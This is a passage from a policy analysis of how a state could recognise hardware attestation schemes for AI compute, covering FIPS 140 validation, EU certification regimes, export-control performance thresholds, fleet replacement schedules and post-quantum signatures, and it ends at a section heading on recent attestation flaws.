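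Performance criteria are best for the start-up. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also asks members to regulate by performance rather than design wherever appropriate. *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote for the UK communications regulator, reviewed eleven approval schemes. It similarly recommends principles over prescriptive rules where possible, because principles adapt better to new technology. However, it was a seven-week desk study, and it covered schemes such as green-building certificates and medical laboratories, where applicants have less to gain from defeating the test. A performance criterion such as "unable to extract the key" also means little until someone specifies the attacker's skill, budget and access to the machine.

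A state can use lists, standards or criteria to determine which schemes qualify, and can add levels or presumptions to any of these to set the legal effect of qualifying. The EU's AI Act uses a presumption for developers of the largest general-purpose models. A developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply, and one that follows neither such a standard nor an approved code of practice must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. The start-up could accept such a rule if the regulator had staff able to judge the alternative means.

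### FIPS 140: private testing and a government decision

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and performs encryption. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use validated modules. The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection, Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, and Levels 3 and 4 require increasing resistance to tampering.

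NIST, the US standards institute, runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The vendor pays an independent laboratory, accredited under a separate programme, to test the module, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016). The laboratory then submits its report with a signed letter recommending validation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, government staff screen the file, assign reviewers and exchange comments with the laboratory, and they issue a certificate only after every point has been settled.

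This second check takes time. In an October 2025 talk, Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, gave queue figures and estimated that the whole programme has about 15 people. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US agencies, published its own count in July 2026. The November figures come from NIST's *Modules In Process List* and *IUT List*.

| Date | Modules in government review | Modules in laboratory testing |
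|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 236 | 243 |
| July 2026 | 285 | 234 |
| November 2026 | 183 | 226 |

The wait for a reviewer is now much shorter. NIST's November review list named 173 cryptographic modules, of which 13 were waiting for a reviewer, nine of them for less than a month. A security engine on Amazon's Nitro cards had waited 301 days from May 2025, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry* by sec-certs, a project that archives certification records. Reviews under the current version of FIPS 140 began in 2022, and only 19 modules had completed them when Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* described the backlog. In February 2024 the validation programme decided to offer interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* says these carried reduced assurance because reviewers examined the modules less rigorously.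 A compute regulator with a long queue would face the same pressure to approve hardware after a less rigorous review.

Laboratory work, corrections and paperwork still take most of two years. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, traced the roughly 19 months from the April 2025 release of new algorithms in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to a certificate in November 2026. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a typical validation takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000.

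At least one AI accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, has completed the process. It has a Level 2 certificate, number 5446, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a notice from the consultancy that NVIDIA used. The chip joined the list of modules under test on 22 February 2024 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*) and was still in process on 24 July 2026 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026). atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July and certificate 5461 to 5 August, so NVIDIA's was probably issued between those dates, about 29 months after testing began. By then NVIDIA was selling Blackwell and had Rubin in production, so a rule that required this certificate would have excluded the H100 until it was two generations old.

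NVIDIA's newer hardware may get through review faster. A security module named after its Vera processor waited only 22 days for a reviewer in the late summer of 2026 and was still under review on 6 November, according to sec-certs. A compute regulator would also handle far fewer products. Hurst counted 854 module records under the current version of the standard, while only a handful of companies make data centre accelerators, and each releases a new generation every year or two. Firmware would create more work than new hardware, because vendors patch it often. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, describes the resulting dilemma, in which a patch that closes a security hole can also invalidate the certified configuration.

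### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

The US government approved the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019. The programme stopped taking new modules under the old version, FIPS 140-2, in April 2022 and scheduled all remaining certificates to move to its "historical" list in September 2026, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives the date as 21 September. The changeover took seven and a half years from approval of the new version to retirement of the old one.

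Historical status lies between approval and prohibition. Agencies may keep using and buying modules with this status for existing systems, but not for new ones. This suits hardware that owners replace slowly, and a compute regulator could give hardware a similar status when its approval expires.

The transition left some companies with a duty they could not meet. A cloud provider might depend on a module whose certificate was about to lapse while its replacement was still awaiting validation. FedRAMP offered such providers three choices: move to a different validated module, keep the historical one, or adopt the new one before its certificate arrived. Providers that took either of the last two had to record an open vulnerability. The agency added that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) describes a similar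 earlier case in July 2022, when a change to a key-exchange standard moved many modules to historical status on one day. A compute rule should define the status of pending schemes in advance.

FIPS 140 would be hard on the start-up, because NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as giving no protection, however good the design. But the criteria are open to every vendor, and the list of certificates records decisions without limiting who may apply. NIST can also update the technical content without rewriting the standard, because it moved its lists of approved algorithms from formal documents to web pages, as its *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods* announced.

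The analogy with AI hardware fails in two places, the first of which is the scope of the certificate. NIST's *Certificate #4941* covers the security coprocessor in one family of AMD server processors at Level 1, and describes it as providing cryptographic algorithms. It does not establish whether an attestation report from a confidential virtual machine is accurate. A rule that accepted "FIPS-validated hardware" would therefore admit a chip that encrypts correctly even if a provider can forge its attestation reports.

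The attacker also differs. An agency that buys a validated module wants its own keys to stay secret, whereas a dishonest compute provider would want to extract the keys from its own hardware. The H100's Level 2 rating means that tampering should leave visible traces, but these help only if someone other than the provider inspects the hardware.

### EU signature devices

Europe's law on electronic signatures is closer to what a compute regulator needs, because it gives legal effect to the output of a certified device. Under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The signer must make it with a qualified signature creation device, such as a smart card.

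The regulation lists performance criteria in its second annex and names no product. The device must keep the signing key reasonably confidential, ensure that the key can in practice occur only once, protect signatures against forgery with current technology, and let the rightful signer prevent others from using the key. Most of these criteria would also work for an attestation key if "signer" were replaced with "chip".

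A body designated by a member state certifies each device, normally by evaluating it under standards that the European Commission has listed. In 2016 the Commission listed standards for devices that stay in the user's hands, but none for devices that a service provider runs remotely for many signers. Where no listed standard exists, the regulation allows the certifying body to use another process with a comparable level of security if it notifies the Commission. Remote signing services could therefore be approved before the standards for them were ready.

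The start-up could use this route to ask a certifying body to assess its unfamiliar design by a comparable method, without waiting for a committee or a change in the law. Once the body had certified the device, the member state would report it to the Commission, which publishes a list of certified devices. Buyers could still check the list, which a device joins by passing the assessment.

Here too, the attacker differs, because a smart card holder rarely gains from extracting the key. Anyone with a copy could sign in the holder's name. Smart cards are also far simpler than a server full of accelerators, yet certification has still missed serious flaws in them. In 2017, researchers found that certified chips in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards generated weak keys.

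### EUCC and its assurance levels

Common Criteria is an international method for evaluating the security of products. A buyers' group or public authority can write a protection profile, which sets out the security requirements for a type of product. A vendor then writes a security target, which states what its product protects and against whom. A laboratory tests that claim. The EU's version, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019.

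The Act defines three assurance levels by the risks they address. "Basic" covers known, simple risks, "substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. EUCC offers only "substantial" and "high", and does not let vendors assess their own products. An accredited private body can issue a certificate at the substantial level. At the high level, the national cybersecurity authority must issue the certificate itself, approve its issue by another body, or delegate the task.

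Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. Another law may also treat a certificate as grounds for presuming compliance. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does this for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, to the extent that the certificate covers the Act's requirements. A compute law could use EUCC certificates in the same way, without setting up a new certification system.

A compute law would have to specify exactly which certificate it requires. A vendor that writes its own security target can choose narrow claims, and many targets assume that the product's administrators are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for a bank's firewall, but for an AI data centre it excludes the main threat, the operator, from the evaluation. The law should therefore name a protection profile that treats the operator as a potential attacker with physical access. That profile would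 have to be written first.

The start-up could obtain a certificate at the substantial level with its own security target. The most demanding tests would be harder to reach, because under EUCC a product must normally belong to a listed technical domain, such as smart cards, or match a listed protection profile, with a narrow exception for other cases. Accelerators do not obviously fit either route. A system of levels can therefore exclude newcomers from the top even without a closed list, because nobody has yet written a test for their products.

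### Grading evidence from AI compute

No published scale appears to grade attestation schemes for AI compute in this way. The nearest proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), sorts audits of AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up against deception. Hardware attestation would be most useful at the top of that range, where an auditor can no longer take the company's records on trust. But the levels grade an audit as a whole, so a regulator could not use them to decide which chips to accept.

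Ansari rates hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Because a mechanism can be ready but weak, this scale is less useful here than the paper's division of adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. A regulator could base levels on a similar division, as in this invented scale.

| Level | Provider's assumed behaviour | Evidence required | Example of use |
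|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes mistakes but does not cheat | Officer's signed statement and billing records | Annual report of capacity |
| 2 | Alters software but leaves the hardware alone | Attestation checked by an independent laboratory | Score on a routine safety evaluation |
| 3 | Opens machines, with a company's budget | Level 2 evidence from a chip tested against physical attack, plus inspections | Evaluation that decides whether a model may be released |
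| 4 | Has a state's resources | Level 3 evidence plus checks that do not depend on the chip | Compliance with a treaty |

*Beyond Training* found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that operates the machines. Ansari argues that even treaties should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break, with inspectors checking for tampering as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. On that view, no chip could qualify for Level 4 on its own, because that level depends on combining evidence.

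PUBLIC warns that the lowest level of a graded scheme may be inadequate compared with the others, while customers see only that a company holds a certificate. The compute law should therefore state which level each kind of claim requires. If it required only "a recognised scheme", providers would have good reason to buy the cheapest certificate.

### Who does the work

PUBLIC distinguishes two meanings of "accreditation". It can mean judging whether a product meets set criteria, or judging whether an organisation is competent to make such judgements. The table uses the second meaning.

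| Body | Work | Legal basis it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Creates the duty to submit evidence, the criteria, the penalties and the right of appeal | Its ordinary power to legislate |
| Regulator | Sets levels, decides applications, publishes the list and appoints verifiers | An express power to make technical rules and to recognise schemes |
| Standards body | Writes report formats, test methods and protection profiles | None, since its text becomes binding only when a rule adopts it |
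| Accreditation body | Checks that laboratories are competent and impartial | A law or rule that names it and gives its decisions effect |
| Laboratory | Tests products and reports the results | Accreditation and a contract, with a rule that gives its report legal weight |

Most countries with a technology industry already have an accreditation body and some security laboratories. But few laboratories can attack a modern accelerator, and the regulator will need at least a small team with enough expertise to disagree with the laboratories. NCCoE's *New Publication* acknowledged in 2026 that, even in a programme that has run since 1995, innovation was outpacing the capacity of vendors, laboratories and validation authorities.

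### Demanding information and dictating hardware

A regulator without a new statute might try to obtain attestation through a general power to demand information. Whether that power is enough depends on what the regulator asks the provider to do. If the provider's machines already produce signed reports, asking for copies is an ordinary request for information. Telling the provider to switch on confidential mode, restart its machines and generate new reports goes further, because it changes how the company runs its business. An order to buy chips of a recognised generation is a rule about equipment, and a court may well find that a power to demand information does not cover it.

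The AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary. These powers apply to the model's developer and do not mention the equipment in a data centre that the developer rents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, whose information-gathering section covers reports, records and inspections. That section supports asking a company how many accelerators it owns, but offers weak support for telling it which ones to install. An ambitious interpretation would be riskier still because American courts have not deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024.

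In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) describe a 2016 dispute in the United States over whether the government could compel Apple to help the FBI get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the FBI's right to demand this help. The FBI then paid a private company to break into the phone, and the court never decided the question. The authors also expect companies to resist compulsory mechanisms on their chips, even when the data collected reveal nothing private.

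When legislatures have wanted the state to have powers over equipment, they have granted them expressly. American police could already obtain wiretap orders in 1994, but new telephone technology was making some hard to carry out. In the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, Congress required carriers to build wiretap capability into their networks. The Act barred law enforcement agencies from demanding any specific design, treated carriers that followed a published industry standard as compliant, and authorised $500 million towards the cost of altering older equipment. A compute law would also have to settle whether to limit providers to a closed list of designs, whether following a standard creates a presumption of compliance, and how to deal with slow fleet replacement.

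In a narrower example, section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require certain online services to use "accredited technology" to detect terrorist material or child sexual abuse material. Ofcom, or someone it appoints, accredits the technology against minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister approves on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom may use the power only if it considers doing so necessary and proportionate in each case.

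A recognition clause for compute could borrow from each of these laws. The following draft is invented.

> (1) The regulator may require a compute provider to submit evidence from a recognised attestation scheme, but only for the claims in Schedule 1 and only where the requirement is proportionate to its cost. (2) The regulator must recognise any scheme that meets the criteria in Schedule 2 at the level the applicant seeks. (3) If an accredited laboratory has certified a scheme against the protection profile in Schedule 3, the scheme is presumed to meet those criteria. (4) An applicant without a certificate may use other evidence of comparable strength to prove that the scheme meets them. (5) The regulator must decide within 180 days and give reasons, and the applicant may appeal. (6) Until the decision, a provider may use the scheme if it also submits another kind of evidence that the regulator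 accepts.

The start-up would apply under paragraph 4 with its laboratory's report, and the provider could install the 5,000 chips in the meantime if it also accepted inspections. The 180-day deadline is doubtful, since FIPS 140 validation has usually taken far longer. If the regulator's failure to decide by then counted as approval, a vendor could win recognition by submitting more paperwork than a small regulator could review in time. If it counted as refusal with a right of appeal, a weak scheme would not be recognised, but a slow regulator could delay a good one for as long as the appeal lasted. When the evidence may decide whether a model is released, delaying a good scheme seems easier to repair than approving a weak one.

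## Which hardware generations to accept

Once a state has recognised an attestation scheme, it has to decide which chips may produce evidence under it. People in the industry usually specify a generation, such as "Hopper or later". That is too imprecise for a rule, which needs a test that a provider and a court would apply in the same way. The available tests can give different results for the same chip.

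### Four definitions of a generation

A rule can define a generation by product name, security feature, firmware level or performance. The table applies these definitions to NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper chip that reached customers in 2024.

| Definition | Example of a rule | Result for the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | "Blackwell or later" | Fails |
| Security feature | "Signs a report of its own firmware and security mode" | Passes |
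| Security feature | "Encrypts traffic between accelerators" | Fails |
| Firmware level | "Runs a version on the approved list" | Depends on the individual machine |
| Performance | "Total processing performance below 21,000" | Passes, at about 15,800 |

Product names are easy to check against an invoice, but the vendor chooses them for marketing. NVIDIA uses the name Blackwell for both gaming cards and the B200, its data centre accelerator. A name can still be a fair proxy for a feature. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) noted that NVIDIA's software for checking which country a chip is in appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips. If the vendor later extended such software to older chips, a rule based on names would needlessly exclude them.

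The regulator cares about security features, but someone has to test for them. A rule should also require that a feature work in the configuration the provider uses, because hardware can support a feature before the software does. For example, NVIDIA sold the B200 for months before its software allowed confidential computing across eight of them.

Firmware versions can differ between machines with the same chip model. Even two H200s from the same batch can differ, and one that fails verification can pass after an update. Every attestation report includes the firmware version, so firmware requirements are the natural way to respond to newly discovered vulnerabilities, although an update can't add a circuit that the chip lacks.

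A chip's performance doesn't affect whether its attestation reports are accurate. But governments already classify chips by performance in law, and a regulator in a hurry might copy those categories.

The most workable arrangement is probably for the law to specify the required hardware features, the regulator to publish a list of models that have them, and the verifier's policy to set minimum firmware versions. Providers could then order from the list, and a vendor whose chip was missing could ask to have it added by showing that it has the required features.

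### Security floors and performance ceilings

A security floor excludes chips that are too old or too simple to give good evidence, while a performance ceiling excludes chips that a government considers too powerful for certain buyers. NVIDIA designed the H20, a slower Hopper chip, for the Chinese market, and Tang and Tran put its power at about a sixth of the H200's. A performance ceiling on exports can allow the H20 and exclude the H200, but a security floor based on features common to the Hopper design would treat them the same.

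US export rules contain the most developed ceiling. They measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). For each number format that the chip handles, the calculation multiplies its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, *S*, by the length of the format in bits, *b*, and the highest product counts:

TPP = max(*b* × *S*).

The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 36,000 (4,500 × 8). A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that vendors cannot avoid the rule by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips.

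Until January 2026, the United States presumed it would refuse licences to export H200-class chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the vendor ships to American customers, and the recipient must screen remote users. The TPP limit is just above that of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200 and which has a TPP of about 20,900 according to AMD's published figures.

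The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 30 April, would set a statutory ceiling on the performance of chips exported to China and other countries of concern. It divides data centre chips into "covered" ones, which need a licence for those countries, and "restricted" ones, for which the government would have to refuse every licence. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 21. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, cites Blackwell-class chips as an example of restricted ones. Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 face much lower limits, starting at a TPP of 4,800 whatever their density. The bill excludes chips that vendors neither design nor market for data centres.

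| Chip | TPP | January 2026 rule, for China | Senate bill, for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review | Covered, so a licence is possible |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial | Restricted, so no licence |
| Invented chip, launched in 2027 with the H200's speed and better attestation | 15,800 | Presumption of denial | Restricted, so no licence |

The last row is awkward for anyone who wants good evidence from Chinese data centres. Under either text, a vendor could hope to sell an H200 there but not an equally fast chip with stronger security, so the date limit freezes the security of the hardware that China can buy at roughly its 2025 level. The limit was presumably meant to stop vendors from designing new products to fit just under the ceiling, which is a real problem. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, just below a threshold of 2,400 in existing export rules. The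 Senate bill would cover the H20 anyway, because it limits memory bandwidth to 1,400 gigabytes per second and the H20 has about 4,000.

Few H200s have gone to China under the January policy. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November NVIDIA's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200s in China, as Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

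Congress is still working on the ceiling. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which a member offered to the annual defence bill in June, used the Senate's thresholds. On 8 December the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee released a new text of the bill, which includes a version of the Act. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that this version would require the government to refuse all licences above a performance threshold and bar it from changing the threshold for 18 months. This would keep Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least that long. Less powerful controlled chips would face the same 50% cap as in the January rule, and Congress would see each proposed licence 15 days in advance. As of 9 December the text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

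This kind of delay makes sense for a ceiling, because Congress wants to stop the executive from raising it. The Senate bill goes further by requiring a 24-month wait after the government submits a national AI strategy, followed by a majority vote of an interagency committee. The same delay would be harmful for a security floor, because the regulator could learn at any time that a hardware generation's attestation evidence is worthless.

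The January rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the chips' claimed performance before export. The laboratory must have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and it may test a sample that it chooses from each batch. A compute regulator could usefully order a similar test of security features on chips arriving at a data centre. Testing a sample would catch a mislabelled batch, but not a single altered chip among thousands.

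The ceiling has also begun to apply directly to compute providers. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a data centre needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in arms-embargoed countries, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain licences.

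A state in one of those five countries could set a floor that conflicts with another government's ceiling. If it required encrypted links between accelerators, its providers would need Blackwell or newer, and each purchase might depend on an American licence. Before setting a floor, the state should check that its providers can lawfully buy enough chips that meet it.

### How other regimes retire hardware

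The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the card companies, approves each payment card terminal model by hardware and firmware version, against a numbered edition of its security requirements. All approvals under an edition expire on the same date, which buyers know years in advance. Expiry mainly affects new purchases. The card networks decide separately when shops must remove terminals already in use.

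The council published the third edition in 2010 and set its approvals to expire in April 2020, then postponed the expiry by a year because of the pandemic. A compute regulator could copy the fixed dates and the separation between buying and using, but it would need shorter periods, since eleven years covers five or six generations of accelerators. Terminals and accelerators face fairly similar threats, because a terminal also sits in somebody else's building and has to protect its keys from people who can open it.

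The EU has gone further with tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Hauliers own these devices and have an obvious reason to falsify the records, so regulators have to suspect the owner, as they do with data centres. New lorries have needed the second version of the "smart" tachograph since August 2023. Lorries that work outside their home country also had to replace older devices, by the end of 2024 for analogue and early digital models and by August 2025 for the first smart version, which had been standard in new vehicles only since June 2019. A lorry registered in the summer of 2023 could therefore need a new tachograph after two years.

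The EU based its requirement on how lorries are used, so those that operate only in their home country may keep their old devices. This exempted a large part of the fleet. Even so, workshops and suppliers struggled with the first deadline, and enforcers agreed to hold off penalties until the end of February 2025. The second version of the device was meant to check authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, but the signals were not ready, and the EU had to allow a transitional model that would need updating later. A rule that required cluster-wide attestation before vendors' software supported it would create the same problem.

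China publishes lists of acceptable processors. In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center issued its first list of products assessed as "secure and reliable", which included 18 processors as well as operating systems and databases. Each product has a level, I or II. The results are valid for three years, so the first set expires in late December 2026 unless the centre renews it. Procurement standards from the finance and industry ministries steer government buyers towards listed products.

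The centre assesses both the product and its developer, including the developer's core technology, security safeguards and ability to keep developing the design. All 18 processors came from Chinese developers, and none from Intel or AMD. The list shows that a state can maintain a short register of named hardware with levels and expiry dates. But it covers central processors rather than accelerators, and its criteria concern control over the technology more than the quality of signed evidence. A buyer cannot tell from the list whether an absent chip is insecure, foreign or untested. A compute regulator that wanted other states to respect its register would have to publish its reasons.

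### Development time and service life

A floor can only require features that chips already have. Some features, such as a tamper-resistant meter of computation, are not yet in any chip. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a feature. It would then take about four more years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

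The second part of that estimate depends on how long providers keep accelerators, and the evidence is mixed. In their accounts, companies assume five or six years. From January 2025 Meta assumed that most of its servers would last five and a half years, while Amazon cut its assumption for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These figures are guesses about value, however, and a machine can keep working after its owner has written it off. In September 2025, about eight years after NVIDIA launched the V100, Microsoft withdrew its main cloud service based on that chip. Google said the same year that some of its own accelerators were still fully used after seven or eight years.

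Some evidence suggests that chips have shorter lives. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that American data centres were already decommissioning H200s, less than two years after the first deliveries. Chips also fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9% would have failed in a year at that rate, though many such faults can be repaired.

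When a large provider retires accelerators, it may sell them to a smaller firm, so the national stock may turn over more slowly than the largest fleets do. Five to six years seems a reasonable planning figure for how long the first owner keeps an accelerator, and some may stay in use for many years after that.

### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

A hypothetical provider has 100,000 accelerators. Of these, 40,000 have no device attestation, 35,000 can attest individually, and the newest 25,000 also support cluster-wide attestation, in which many chips prove their state as one system. Each year the provider adds 30,000 of the newest kind and retires the 20,000 oldest.

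| End of year | Total | No attestation | Device attestation only | Cluster-wide attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 (25%) |
| 1 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 | 55,000 (50%) |
| 2 | 120,000 | 0 | 35,000 | 85,000 (71%) |
| 3 | 130,000 | 0 | 15,000 | 115,000 (88%) |
| 4 | 140,000 | 0 | 0 | 140,000 (100%) |

With *t* in years and the fleet in thousands, the number without device attestation is 40 − 20*t* and the total is 100 + 10*t*. Device attestation reaches 90% of the fleet when

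40 − 20*t* = 0.1(100 + 10*t*),

which gives *t* = 30/21, or about 1.4 years. For cluster-wide attestation the 40 becomes 75, and *t* = 65/21, or about 3.1 years. A feature that no chip in the fleet had at the start would need 90/21, or about 4.3 years from its first delivery, which is close to the four years in the estimate that Ansari cites.

Under grandfathering, the floor applies to new purchases and the provider may keep its existing chips. If the provider sticks to its plans, its fleet changes as the table shows and no chip retires early. But the exemption gives the provider a reason to keep old accelerators longer, because they become the only ones it can use without producing evidence. If it kept all its accelerators and still bought 30,000 a year, device attestation would take ten years to reach 90%. Higher electricity bills would discourage this, but a provider with something to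 hide might pay them. Grandfathering therefore needs an end date, and the exemption should lapse when a chip is sold.

A phase-in sets a date after which every accelerator must meet the floor, and the cost of early replacement depends heavily on that date. If the provider had to have cluster-wide attestation across its fleet by the end of year 2, it would have to switch off 35,000 working accelerators, or 29% of the fleet, about ten months early on average. With a deadline at the end of year 3, it would retire 15,000 four or five months early. With a deadline at the end of year 4, it would retire none early, but the regulator would wait two more years for full evidence.

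A limit by use resembles the tachograph rule. The provider may keep its older chips, but only the newest kind may run regulated work, such as a safety evaluation that decides whether a developer can release a model. The 25,000 newest accelerators are far more than most evaluations need, so this rule could start at once. Its weakness is that the older chips could run undeclared work. If each of the 40,000 oldest chips delivers 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days without producing an attestation report. The regulator would have to monitor those chips by other means, such as power readings and inspections, until the provider retired them.

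The three approaches work better together, as in this invented clause, which counts from year 0.

> (1) From the start, a provider may install only accelerators that support cluster-wide attestation, and only those accelerators may run the work in Schedule 1. (2) After year 2, a provider may not use an accelerator for AI work if it lacks device attestation. (3) After year 4, the same ban applies to accelerators that lack cluster-wide attestation. (4) An accelerator that changes hands must meet the rule for new installations. (5) The regulator may postpone a date by up to one year if providers cannot obtain enough qualifying hardware.

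The example provider would not have to retire any accelerators early under this schedule, but a firm that had bought mostly second-hand hardware might. If 80,000 of its 100,000 accelerators were unattested and it retired only 10,000 a year, it would still have 60,000 to switch off after year 2. The regulator should collect the ages of every provider's fleet before it sets the dates, and publish the reasons for any postponement, since a provider that expects delays has less reason to prepare.

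### Cryptography fixed in silicon

A working chip can fall below the floor if its signature scheme stops being secure. Hopper accelerators sign with elliptic-curve keys, as most current attestation hardware does. A large enough quantum computer could calculate a chip's private key from the public key in the manufacturer's certificate. Anyone with such a machine could then forge the chip's reports without physical access to it. No publicly known quantum computer is close to that size, but hardware that providers buy now may still be running in the 2030s.

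In August 2024, NIST published its first standards for post-quantum signatures, which should resist such an attack. Its draft transition plan would disallow elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. The US National Security Agency wants new equipment for national security systems to support post-quantum algorithms from January 2027.

Software can switch signature algorithms with an update, but the code that checks a chip's first firmware at start-up often cannot, because it sits in read-only memory and accepts only the kind of signature its designers built in. If an attacker can forge that signature, the chip will load the attacker's firmware. Adding a post-quantum key in later firmware does not solve this, because the malicious firmware runs first and can interfere with everything after it. Start-up circuits may also lack room for a larger signature. One made with the strongest version of ML-DSA,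 NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve kind that Hopper uses.

Some designs can stay acceptable for longer. DICE derives a chip's secrets with hash functions, and quantum computers are not known to break good hash functions. The firmware could derive a post-quantum key from such a secret. The manufacturer would still have to certify the new key, and the only proof that it came from a genuine chip might be a signature made with the chip's old key. The manufacturer would therefore have to enrol every chip before anybody could forge those signatures. A regulator could accept only chips enrolled by a set date.

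New chips will need the post-quantum check in read-only memory from the start. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, added ML-DSA in its second version. Adding such a block to an accelerator still takes a design cycle, followed by testing. Hurst's figure of about 19 months from the release of new algorithms to a FIPS 140 certificate was for a software library, which is much easier to change than a chip.

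Suppose the example provider starts in December 2026, and all its new accelerators have post-quantum start-up from the end of year 2. By then it has 120,000 accelerators without the feature. With the same arrivals and retirements, the feature reaches 90% of the fleet about 5.1 years later, in early 2034. That leaves a comfortable margin if the regulator stops accepting elliptic-curve signatures at the end of 2035. If it stops at the end of 2030, 80,000 of the fleet's 140,000 accelerators would fail. All 80,000 would support cluster-wide attestation, and the newest would be two years old.

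The regulator can reduce that loss by announcing the date now and naming the algorithm required at each step, including the check in read-only memory. A requirement to "support post-quantum cryptography" would be too loose, since a chip could meet it with one updated program. Once elliptic-curve signatures can be forged, a five-year-old report will be convincing only if the regulator can show that it existed before then. Verifiers should therefore start recording hashes of reports in a dated public log while the old signatures are still secure.

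## How attestation fails and how recognition is withdrawn

A regulator can announce the end of elliptic-curve signatures years in advance, but it rarely gets that much notice of a flaw in a chip. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown how to forge attestation reports on server processors that providers use today. Firmware updates fix some of these flaws, but others last as long as the processor does, so a state needs a rule for withdrawing recognition from hardware it has already accepted.

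### Whom confidential computing protects

Vendors built confidential computing for cloud customers. AMD (2020) presented SEV-SNP for customers who wanted to shield their virtual machines from the cloud's administrators and from bugs in the provider's systems. The provider also wants this protection to work, because it sells the protection and loses business if it fails. It also keeps strangers out of the building. A regulator, however, may have to suspect the provider itself. The provider employs the guards, so nobody raises an alarm when it opens one of its own machines.

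Gloria Z doubts that the market will close this gap, because a company that sells private AI services gains little from defending them against extreme adversaries. Research designs often adopt the vendors' assumptions too. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large AI models, treats NVIDIA's H100 as trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, including swapping the accelerators. A developer could use such a scheme to convince a customer, but it would not be enough for a regulator.

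### Findings of 2025 and 2026

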